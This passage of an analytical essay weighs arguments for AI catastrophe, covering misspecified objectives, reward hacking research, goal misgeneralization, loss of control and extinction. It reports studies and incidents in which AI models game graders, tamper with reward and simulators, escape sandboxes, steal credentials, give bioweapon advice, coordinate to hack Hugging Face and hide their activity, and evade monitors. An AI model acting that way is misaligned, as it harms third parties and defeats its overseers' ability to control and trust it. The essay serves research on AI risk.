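With the square roots, each good has diminishing returns but can partly make up for a lack of the other, so people lose 29% of the value. In the bottom row, each good is useless without the other, like left and right shoes, so people lose everything. The system makes things worse in both rows, so the claim about misspecified objectives holds in both, but fragility holds only in the bottom row. Yudkowsky in effect thinks that human values are more like the bottom row.

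A misspecified objective can also work well at first. In the square-root case, a world that starts with 20 units of *x* and 80 of *y* has a value of 13.4. As the system moves units into *x*, the value rises to 14.1 at the even split, so anyone judging by early results would approve. The value then falls, returning to 13.4 when *x* has 80 units and reaching 10 when *x* has all 100.

### A theorem about neglected goods

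*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, people care about *L* attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. People's utility *U* is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Limited resources force trade-offs between attributes, and each attribute has a minimum value.

If the robot's optimization converges, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly and increasing one in its objective, so it would not have converged. This need not be a disaster. In the square-root example, the minimum is zero, and the outcome still has a value of 10 to people.

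Their main theorem gives the condition for unlimited harm. Let *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 mean that the world has enough resources for state *s*. The condition is that for every level of utility *u*, the set

$$\{\,s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s)\ge u\,\}$$

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, any big enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, then for any objective that omits an attribute, and for any *u* however low, the robot eventually pushes utility below *u*, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The converse also holds, so without compactness there is no such guarantee.

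The condition holds, for example, if people value ln *x* + ln *y* and each attribute is measured by its logarithm. An even split of 100 units is then worth 7.8. With 99.99 units in *x* and 0.01 in *y*, the value is about zero, and it falls without limit as *y* shrinks. The shoes don't fit the model, because the theorem requires that more of any attribute is always better, and an extra left shoe adds nothing.

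So the theorem shows when an incomplete objective leads to unlimited harm, but not that human values or the real world meet the condition. It also assumes the objective never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if they regularly give the robot a new objective covering the attributes that matter most at the time. For this to work, the robot must not waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or prevent them from changing its objective. Other premises of the argument for catastrophe concern these conditions. A fast takeoff would leave people too little time to react, and a power-seeking system would have a reason to stop them from changing its objective.

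### How much designers would have to specify

Most known examples of reward hacking, in which a system scores well by a route its designers did not intend, are harmless. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept this and ask when reward hacking would stop being harmless. They consider objectives that judge only outcomes, and compare two ways a robot can be badly uninformed. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen objective rearranges the world to suit that objective. By their definition, an outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two results.

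Under their assumptions, a highly capable agent can stay above the threshold only if its objective contains at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\,D$$

bits of information about what the designers want. *D* measures how far the threshold is above the value that an arbitrary objective would produce, and it grows as that value approaches zero. *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest to reach. A small *p* raises the requirement because designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable and have to supply a great many alternatives.

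Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that designers might need millions or billions of them. But the formula alone doesn't give such figures. If the best outcome is worth 1, the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary objective yields 0.01, and *p* is one in a billion, then *D* is about 2.3 bits and the whole requirement is about 290 megabytes. Language models train on far more text than that, though only some of it is informative about what people want.

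A far smaller *p* would make the requirement hopeless to meet even if acceptable outcomes were fairly common. With *p* at one in a billion, it is hopeless only if acceptable outcomes are extremely rare, because picking out some acceptable outcome takes much less information than describing one in full. Assuming they are that rare is close to assuming that value is fragile. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this to allow perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes, but still allow none between groups. That seems too pessimistic about human values.

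Marklund and colleagues' example of an electricity company is convincing even without the theorem. The company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective systems shut down parts of the grid when sensor readings get too high, so the agent raises the limits and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Engineers could rule out this trick once they had seen it, but they could not list every such trick beforehand. A less capable agent might not find any of them. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a crude objective can improve on the safe but useless starting point if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, so good results with weak systems are poor evidence that the same objective will work with stronger ones.

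### Reward hacking that spreads

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to compression, meaning that training reduces a rich set of human values to something much simpler, such as a single score or a pass mark. A model that learns to cheat on a coding test has exploited one bad test, but the worry is that it may also learn to misbehave elsewhere.

Anthropic tested this on a large scale by training a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments from real production training, all of which the researchers knew to be open to cheating (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*). They consider this a plausible imitation of a training run at a company that had made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking. The model, called Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole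 credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the same model never carried out an unauthorized attack. To satisfy a grader, Hacker-Opus also gave advice on building bioweapons, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward.

Yet Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader and no way to earn a high score by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the task. The results are strong evidence that misspecified rewards can cause serious misbehaviour outside the tasks where a model learned to cheat, but they are also evidence against the idea that a slightly wrong objective makes a system bad in every respect. The good behaviour is only partly reassuring, because ordinary alignment tests would mostly have missed the misbehaviour.

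Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute got more mixed results with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They were trying to reproduce a November 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat during training also misbehaved on unrelated tests. They trained four models on hard programming problems that a model could pass by cheating, for instance by ending the program with a success code before the tests ran. In one version, the prompt described the cheats but asked the model not to use them. In another, the model had previously trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described the cheats.

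All four models learned to cheat in most of the runs with prompts, but only two did in the runs with documents alone. Misbehaviour beyond cheating was inconsistent. In the four document runs that produced cheating, overall misalignment scores ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of that came from one test in which the model could frame a colleague, with rates from 15% to 65%. Golechha and colleagues also ran the same training with the cheats disabled. The larger of the two models was clearly more misaligned when the cheats were available, but the result for the smaller one was less certain. The documents alone raised two models' misalignment scores before any reinforcement learning, so cheating can't fully explain the misalignment.

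Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for a more general tendency to do whatever the grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward one style of code while the company's leadership prefers another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy writes the first style 90% of the time and the second copy does so 20% of the time, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour.

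They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In a separate check, training an open model to hack rewards raised its gap from 33 points to 86. The later o3 version's honesty, which matters more than coding style, also depended much more on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty. A company could therefore end up with a model that follows the reward instead of the company's wishes, even when the model knows the two conflict.

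### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the objective is correct. In the coin experiment, the reward was correct, but during training the agent could earn it equally well by pursuing the goal of running to the end of the level.

That experiment comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which reports the same thing in other games. The researchers trained one agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys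 were useless.

This problem has a different remedy from a bad reward. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. If the reward were wrong, more varied training would only teach the wrong goal more thoroughly. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann point out that an agent that predicts the world better may also plan more effectively towards the wrong goal.

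In large language models, it can be hard to tell a misspecified objective from goal misgeneralization. OpenAI's InstructGPT competently answered questions about how to commit crimes, which its developers had not intended. The model may have generalized helpfulness too broadly, or the people rating its answers may have rewarded such replies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* treats goal misgeneralization as closely related to reward hacking, which is reasonable for describing the symptoms but doesn't help in choosing a fix.

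### Models that can describe human values

Language models challenge the expectation that human values would be nearly impossible to specify. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that people at MIRI expected trouble with two separate tasks: producing an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and getting an AI to care about that function. He thinks GPT-4 came close to completing the first, because it usually gives a sensible answer when asked whether an outcome is good or bad.

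Barnett illustrates what has changed with a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and he called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett doesn't expect models in the near future to fail so dramatically at such a task. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not predict that AI would understand language this well so early.

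The usual reply, which Barnett sets out himself, is that understanding was never the hard part, because an AI may know what people want and not care. Barnett agrees that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to lack an understanding of human values, and that GPT-4 doesn't solve the problem of caring. He claims only that specifying values has turned out to be easier than MIRI said, and he seems to be right.

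There is now plenty of evidence that models can know what they should do and still not do it. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 rationalized fixing prices in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical. Højmark and colleagues asked a model late in its training for a random odd number, but left a stray note in view indicating that the grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. It had understood the request, so a better description of what the user wanted would not have helped.

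Ordinary human judgement may also not be good enough for a very powerful optimizer. A model that rates 999 plans in 1,000 correctly is a useful adviser to someone choosing among three plans. A superintelligence that searches billions of plans for the highest rating will probably find some that the model has badly overrated. How much this matters depends on fragility. A plan that passes ordinary human judgement will usually be tolerable if value falls off gently, but even a small mistake in the ratings could be ruinous if it falls off steeply.

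### Harm without a worthless future

The narrower claim, that particular systems with misspecified objectives cause harm, doesn't support the original conclusion that futures shaped by slightly wrong values tend to be nearly worthless. Suppose AI systems come to run most of the world's hospitals, schools and courts, and slightly undervalue privacy. People would have a real grievance, but they might still live long and happy lives. How much harm a misspecified objective causes depends on what it omits, how powerful the system is and whether anyone can still correct it.

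The narrower claim, that misspecified objectives lead to unwanted behavior, is easier to defend because people can test it. Anthropic could train a model on 80 flawed environments and see what it did, whereas nobody can run an experiment on whether a galaxy of beings with values slightly different from ours would be worth anything. The narrower claim also allows for developers to fix a faulty reward after a failure, provided they survive it.

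Yudkowsky's later argument relies less on fragility than his 2009 essay did. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he explains that by calling alignment lethally difficult he means that present techniques are not on course to produce even an AI that will almost certainly refrain from killing literally everyone, not that AI must match human values exactly. Someone who thinks value is quite robust could accept the claim about present techniques, because a goal that leaves no people alive is far from human values.

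## Loss of control without a decisive strategic advantage

An AI system with bad goals can cause a global catastrophe only if people can't stop it. In the classical argument, people can't stop the first superintelligence because it has a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as a lead large enough for complete world domination. The concerned scientists mostly leave this premise out. They give other reasons why people might be unable to stop AI systems, some much better supported than others.

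### One system ahead of everyone

In Bostrom's story, a single AI system improves itself until it is far more capable than any person or rival. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, sums up what it could then do in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). It could hack software worldwide, manipulate people and quickly make a fortune. It would plan well enough to avoid any takeover attempt that people might detect and stop. It would also develop weapons that are quick and cheap to build and powerful enough to defeat human armies.

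The story depends on nobody else having a comparable system, because such a system might detect the hacking or develop the same weapons. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) calls this kind of sudden takeover the stereotyped image of an AI catastrophe and says a real one would probably look different.

### Many systems at once

Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity even if it were no smarter than a skilled person. He assumes a company builds a system that can do anything a remote worker can. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn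 money to rent more hardware, and their number could reach billions.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that the resources used to train a model will be able to run millions of copies of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Five million copies at 50 times human speed would do the work of 250 million people. Chan and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI's present computing power is lower by a factor of ten or more, at 20 million automated researchers, but even that is several times the size of any standing army.

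Whether AI systems would coordinate is much more doubtful than whether there would be many of them, and Karnofsky assumes that they would. He asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" AI systems work together to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reason for later essays. When critics object that many companies and governments will have AI systems that balance one another, he answers that only the total resources of AIs and humans matter. That is true if all the AIs are on one side, but if half of them are helping people, they do balance one another as the critics expect.

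A secret plan among many independent systems would be very fragile. If 1,000 systems each had a 1% chance of giving it away, the chance that none of them did would be

$$0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004$$

or about 1 in 23,000. Copies of one model are far from independent, though. If one copy would keep quiet, the others probably would too, and the chance of secrecy could be close to 99%. Having the same training doesn't guarantee a common cause either. Two copies that each want a high reward for themselves may end up as rivals.

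Christiano's version requires less plotting. Training favours systems that perform well, and a system that wants influence has a reason to perform well because people give more responsibility to systems that do. If developers select the systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best way to gain influence. These systems behave well while people could still recover from a revolt. Their incentives change once society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then make a few systems misbehave, and the disruption could lead others to do the same. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure, and it can happen without the systems communicating.

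Christiano was unsure how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Training changes a system gradually, so it might instil roughly the right goals before the system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He also expected his scenario to fit less well the faster AI advanced. In a fast enough takeoff, few systems would be in use outside the laboratory, and the danger would be closer to the one Bostrom described. Christiano now expects a fast takeoff, so his account of losing control without a decisive advantage is less relevant to his current warning than it was in 2019.

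Scientists can now cite a real case of unplanned coordination among AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Chan and colleagues report that the agents communicated over a makeshift message board and gained unauthorized access to the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and tried to tamper with the records of their activity. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), an independent investigation by METR found that about 700 agents had attacked the company over six days, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. People had first thought that only one or two agents were involved in the attack.

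The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can organize themselves on a large scale without anyone asking them to, but much weaker evidence that they would unite against humanity. All the agents were trying to get past the same hacking test, so each had an obvious reason to help the others. AI systems working for rival companies or armies would usually have conflicting assignments, so they would need a stronger reason to cooperate.

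This route still keeps part of Bostrom's premise. A coalition of AI systems that can defeat everyone else has a decisive advantage collectively, although no single member has one. The scientists' argument doesn't require one project to outrun all the others, but it still requires AI systems as a group to become stronger than people.

### Power given away

People could also lose control even if no AI system seeks power. The 2024 *Science* paper mentioned this possibility briefly, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including David Krueger, worked it out in detail in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. All three also need human work and thought to run, which forces them to keep people alive and fairly cooperative.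 AI could end that dependence, which is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

People earn money mainly by working and spend it on things they want. Payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI does the work, most of the money stops going to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what people want. Firms that insist on close human oversight can lose business, as the *Science* paper also argued. Employers also face taxes and rules on human labour that don't apply to AI. People who expect machines to take a job stop training for it, which makes them easier to replace.

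Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, meaning that people remain well off but lose influence. Suppose all income goes to people at first, and their income then grows by 2% a year while an economy run by AI grows by 20%. After twenty years, people have about 49% more to spend, but their share of the economy is only

$$\left(\frac{1.02}{1.20}\right)^{20}\approx 0.04$$

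or 4%. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. If spending on land grew as fast as the economy and the supply of land stayed fixed, land in this example would become 38 times as expensive. Entertainment and medicine might be almost free, but many people could no longer afford somewhere to live.

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as ideas and practices that compete to spread. Until now, all of these have needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another would remove that limit. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the material entered the training data of later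 models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because it was easy for AI models to reproduce.

States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies, and even a dictator needs police who will obey. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and machines do the policing, a government can lose much less by ignoring its citizens. The closest existing parallel is a state that relies on oil revenue and so has less reason to listen to the public.

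Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another can move the problem instead of solving it. If the state taxed AI profits and gave everyone an income, for instance, it would have a strong hold over citizens, who would have no economic hold over it. Companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising to keep regulation weak, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

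Christiano's 2019 essay helps explain why people might not notice in time that they are losing control. AI makes it easier to pursue easily measured goals, such as reducing reported crime, than the goals people care about, such as preventing crime. An automated police force rewarded for fewer complaints might eventually suppress them. Investors might own ever more profitable companies while AI advisers misled them about what their money was achieving. People would be getting richer for a while, so informed observers could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong.

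On this route, competitive pressure could cause people as a whole to lose their influence without any AI system gaining a decisive advantage, even if every system followed its instructions. There is good evidence that competition leads companies to delegate work to AI, since AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic. The evidence that people couldn't reverse the process is much weaker. They start with nearly all the votes and property, and could use them while they still count. Norway has drawn large revenues from oil for half a century and is still a democracy, which suggests that institutions can survive when a state depends less on its citizens' work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, also points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment or a political backlash might interrupt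 it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the premise of competitive pressure in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Companies in many industries, including steamboats, meatpacking and mining, raced to cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the costs of their accidents. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has done well, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. These are good counterexamples for companies under one government, but they are less reassuring about rival states, which have no regulator above them. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

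### Escape without conquest

An AI system could also escape its operators' control and stay outside it without dominating anyone. Chan and colleagues worry that more capable successors to the Hugging Face agents could form persistent networks outside their developers' computers and act against human interests. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control to include such a case, in which the system operates outside effective control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible.

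For this to happen, containment has to fail and keep failing. Suppose that each week defenders remove 30% of the copies of an escaped system, and each surviving copy sets up half a new one on average. The population then multiplies by

$$0.7\times 1.5 = 1.05$$

every week and is nearly 13 times as large after a year. If defenders remove 35% instead, the multiplier is 0.975, and the population falls by almost three quarters. As in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, the critical value is 1. Capable AI models also need expensive chips, so escaped copies would have to steal or rent them without attracting attention.

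The July incident shows that containment can fail at a leading company, but not that escaped agents can persist. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and changed its credentials. It found no sign that the agents had altered any public models or datasets. US lawmakers still cited the escape as an example when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that month.

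Huang and colleagues have tried to measure how close current models are to causing a loss of control in this sense. They scored 13 models on misaligned motive, ability to cause harm and skill at evading monitoring. They then multiplied the three scores, because a model that monitors reliably catch is not very dangerous even if it is capable and badly motivated. A model that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, for example, gets only 0.064. They compared these combined scores with the models' behaviour in 400 simulated cases, where a failure meant carrying out a harmful objective without the monitor noticing, and found a correlation of 0.84 across models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini failed more often, largely because it was better at evading the monitor.

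That correlation is high partly because Huang and colleagues built each simulated case around the same traits that went into the score, so a model that deceives evaluators in one test will tend to do so in the other. The monitor, GPT-4.1, was also older and weaker than many of the models it monitored. The study is decent evidence that current models have traits that would contribute to an escape, and that these traits vary a lot between models. Huang and colleagues say the risk has not yet fully materialised.

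Persistence is therefore a fairly modest extension of what has already happened, but it is also the furthest from a global catastrophe. An escaped system might steal money and computing power for years, as criminal gangs do, while governments and armies carried on as before. Bales makes a related point about takeovers in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, arguing that anyone who shows that AI systems might seize vast power must still show that people would lose theirs as a result. An escaped system becomes a threat to everyone only if it keeps growing, finds allies among other AI systems, or gains control of something people can't do without.

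### A state with the advantage

A 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues brings back decisive strategic advantage, but for a state rather than an AI. They fear that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a "modest lead" in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberwarfare. Rivals that saw this coming might threaten or attack first. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks states and companies place on one another only work while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else.

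The connection between speed and advantage is the same as Bostrom's. Suppose AI software improves sixfold a year, and one country is six months ahead of another. Its software is then about 2.4 times as good. If both countries come to make progress ten times as fast and the gap stays at six months, the leader has the equivalent of five years' extra progress, and

$$6^{5}\approx 7{,}800$$

times better software. The gap in time hasn't changed, but its military value could have changed enormously.

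Better software doesn't automatically produce weapons, and Chan and colleagues think the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power. They cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. But if progress were ten times faster, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace, so the technology would have to spread much faster to have the same effect.

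In Bostrom's argument, the AI needs bad goals and a way to escape its makers' control. But a state with a decisive advantage could do great harm with AI that obeys it perfectly, so this danger doesn't depend on orthogonality or power-seeking. Its dependence on the intelligence explosion explains why the premise of a decisive advantage was absent from the scientists' earlier warnings and returned in later ones that included the explosion.

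### Whether capability brings power

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection applies to Bostrom's story and to most of its replacements. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that AI can become far more capable without becoming more powerful. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay divides the path to loss of control into two steps, from capability to power and from power to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence mostly take the first step for granted and try to prevent the second by giving AI good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on preventing the first with familiar engineering methods, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong.

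The distinction between capability and power is sound. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, notes that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. People like Stalin are powerful largely because others carry out their orders. But this is only partly reassuring about AI, since Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and governments to give AI systems this kind of power.

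Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained human teams at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, the comparison assumes that the AI helping people is on their side. In Karnofsky's scenario, the assistants are part of the revolt, so people would have to manage without them.

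Scott Alexander and his colleagues reply more directly in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to make all the supposed limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many of the limits lie outside the AI, in laws, institutions and the physical world, so a better design can't remove them. Their answer is convincing for a drug that needs a clinical trial, but less so for computer security, where a more capable system can find a hole that a weaker one missed.

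The guide also maintains that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The Hugging Face incident counts against that. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents, which is the kind of restriction Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but hundreds of them got out anyway. OpenAI then tightened the security of its testing environment, which fits their view better. OpenAI and two outside research firms published reports on the incident, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI says the tighter security will slow its research while it fixes the flaws. Kulveit and colleagues would expect a company that keeps accepting such delays to fall behind one that doesn't.

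## Whether the argument still reaches extinction

People could lose control of AI systems without dying out. The classical argument included premises that led from loss of control to extinction. The concerned scientists have weakened or dropped most of those premises, and their replacements give weaker support for the conclusion that people would die out.

### Four outcomes

Writers on AI risk use "catastrophe" for at least four different outcomes:

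- A recoverable disaster. Many people die, but the survivors stay in charge and rebuild.
- A permanent loss of human control. AI systems decide what happens from then on, though people may live comfortably.
- A future with little of value. Whatever fills the world is worth almost nothing, whether or not some people are still alive.
- Extinction.

Extinction and a future with little of value both count as existential catastrophes, but a recoverable disaster doesn't. A permanent loss of control is a borderline case, since benevolent machines might govern well. Extinction isn't always the worst of the four outcomes. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, notes that Bostrom's definition of existential risk concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life" and not humanity alone. Under that definition, the death of every human being might not count if machines with rich lives replaced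 us. Kulveit and colleagues describe the opposite case, Bostrom's "Disneyland with no children", as a civilization that keeps growing after it has optimized away human consciousness.

In the classical argument, a premise connected each of these outcomes to the next. Nobody can remove a system with a decisive strategic advantage, so the loss of control is permanent. If value is fragile, a system permanently in control with slightly wrong goals produces a future worth almost nothing. And if the system seeks unlimited resources, it takes the matter and energy that people need to live.

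Bengio's own account stops earlier. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a blog post from 2023, asks readers to put probabilities on four statements. *A* is that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. *B* is that someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal, *C* that someone will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and *D* that existing defences will protect us anyway. The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

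$$P_A\,\bigl(1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)\bigr)\,(1-P_D)$$

Bengio's argument has no factor for whether anyone survives. He counts severe damage to human rights and democracy as catastrophic, and calls the survival of humanity "a low bar". He still took this view in October 2025, when Fortune (2025) quoted him mentioning extinction alongside "less radical events that are still catastrophic", such as the destruction of democracies. Someone who accepts every step of his argument must therefore conclude that there is a serious risk of disaster, but need not accept any particular estimate of the risk of extinction.

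### The International AI Safety Reports on consequences

The first International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio and published in January 2025, most clearly acknowledges the gap between losing control of AI and catastrophe. It says the consequences of losing control "would not necessarily be catastrophic", and gives the example of computer viruses, which have long been able to spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without causing the internet to collapse. It adds that researchers have described the pathways from lost control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes".

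The 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, hardly goes further. They define loss of control so that regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". This makes the loss close to permanent by definition, whereas Bostrom had argued that it would be permanent. Their section on loss of control has no passage like the earlier one about consequences, and it lists a lack of detailed threat modelling among the gaps in the evidence.

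They do say more about what would make a loss of control severe. The severity depends largely on where people have deployed the system, including how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, which channels the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. An AI that helps run an energy grid can do far more damage than a customer service chatbot. These factors explain how a loss of control could become a very large disaster, but such a disaster can still leave most people alive.

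Bengio, Clare and colleagues also report that experts disagree about whether extinction is plausible. The sceptics they describe doubt that AI will ever have the necessary abilities, or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Both are objections to the claim that people will lose control. Both sides say much less about what would happen afterwards.

### Displaced species

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper on superintelligent agents discusses the last step, from losing control to extinction, more fully than any of the other scientists do. It defends this step partly by saying that many AI researchers think losing control could end in extinction, and cites the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and the AI Impacts survey. The statement is poor support because it doesn't describe a route to extinction and Bengio himself signed it.

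They also compare AI with an invasive species. A predator depends on its prey, so it would harm itself by hunting the prey to extinction. But AI companies are designing systems to do what people do, which puts AI in competition with people for the same niche. Bengio and colleagues point out that people are now causing a mass extinction of other species without intending to.

The comparison with invasive species is a good answer to anyone who thinks that machines would need to hate us. It doesn't show that we would go extinct, though, and the paper's wording leaves room for survival, since it says a native species that loses to an invader tends to end up in "a diminished role, if it survives at all". People wiped out the dodo, but rats and crows do well in our cities. The outcome depends on whether the newcomer takes or destroys something the other species can't live without. The comparison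 illustrates that possibility, but it needs a separate argument about what AI systems would take.

### War and engineered plagues

People and AI systems might also fight each other. Bengio and colleagues argue that peace between self-preserving parties is stable only while each can destroy the other, and that when one human group has been much more powerful than another, the weaker group has usually fared badly. They add that a rogue AI could do more damage if it could design biological weapons or control robots.

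Killing everyone is much harder than killing almost everyone. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000, far more than the human population at some points in prehistory. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the policy research organization RAND Corporation, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction would not be easy to cause. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, he and his colleagues judged it possible but extremely difficult, and considered pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change.

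The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies such risks, replied that an AI in control would be in no hurry. It could have billions of years to carry out its plans, and human rulers have managed to destroy whole populations with primitive technology. Time does make a large difference. If each of five successive attacks killed 99% of the people still alive, the expected number of survivors would be

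$$8\times10^{9}\times 0.01^{5} = 0.8$$

(The real number would probably be higher, since survivors of the early attacks would tend to be the most isolated or resistant people.)

The Observatory's reply makes a convincing case that an AI could kill everyone, provided that humans had permanently lost control of it. In the classical argument, a decisive advantage guaranteed that loss of control. The reply also doesn't explain why an AI would want to kill everyone. An AI that still relied on human workers to run power stations and chip factories would destroy itself by killing them, and Bengio and colleagues expect a rogue system in that position to bribe, persuade and hack instead. Once robots could replace those workers, the AI would be so strong that scattered survivors would pose very little threat to it.

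In the coffee robot example, the robot disables its switch when *pV* is greater than *c* + *w*. For a superintelligence facing a few remaining people, *p* would be tiny, but it may still be enough, because *c*, the effort and resources needed to remove them, might be tiny too. Whether the superintelligence removed them would then depend mostly on *w*, the weight that its goals give to leaving people alone.

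### Marginalization and accumulative risk

In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence because economies and states stop needing them. This doesn't require AI systems to have the goal of killing anyone. If people can't reverse the process, it leads directly to a permanent loss of control. In a 2002 passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Bostrom described a similar ending, which he called a "whimper", where evolutionary development erodes humanity's core values over a relatively long time.

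Slow marginalization would cause extinction only if people lost the means to buy food and shelter and nobody with resources was willing to provide them. Feeding everyone would cost a tiny part of an economy many times larger than today's, so a little charity from a few rich owners, or from the machines, could keep people alive. Slow marginalization is therefore a better argument for a future with little of value than for extinction.

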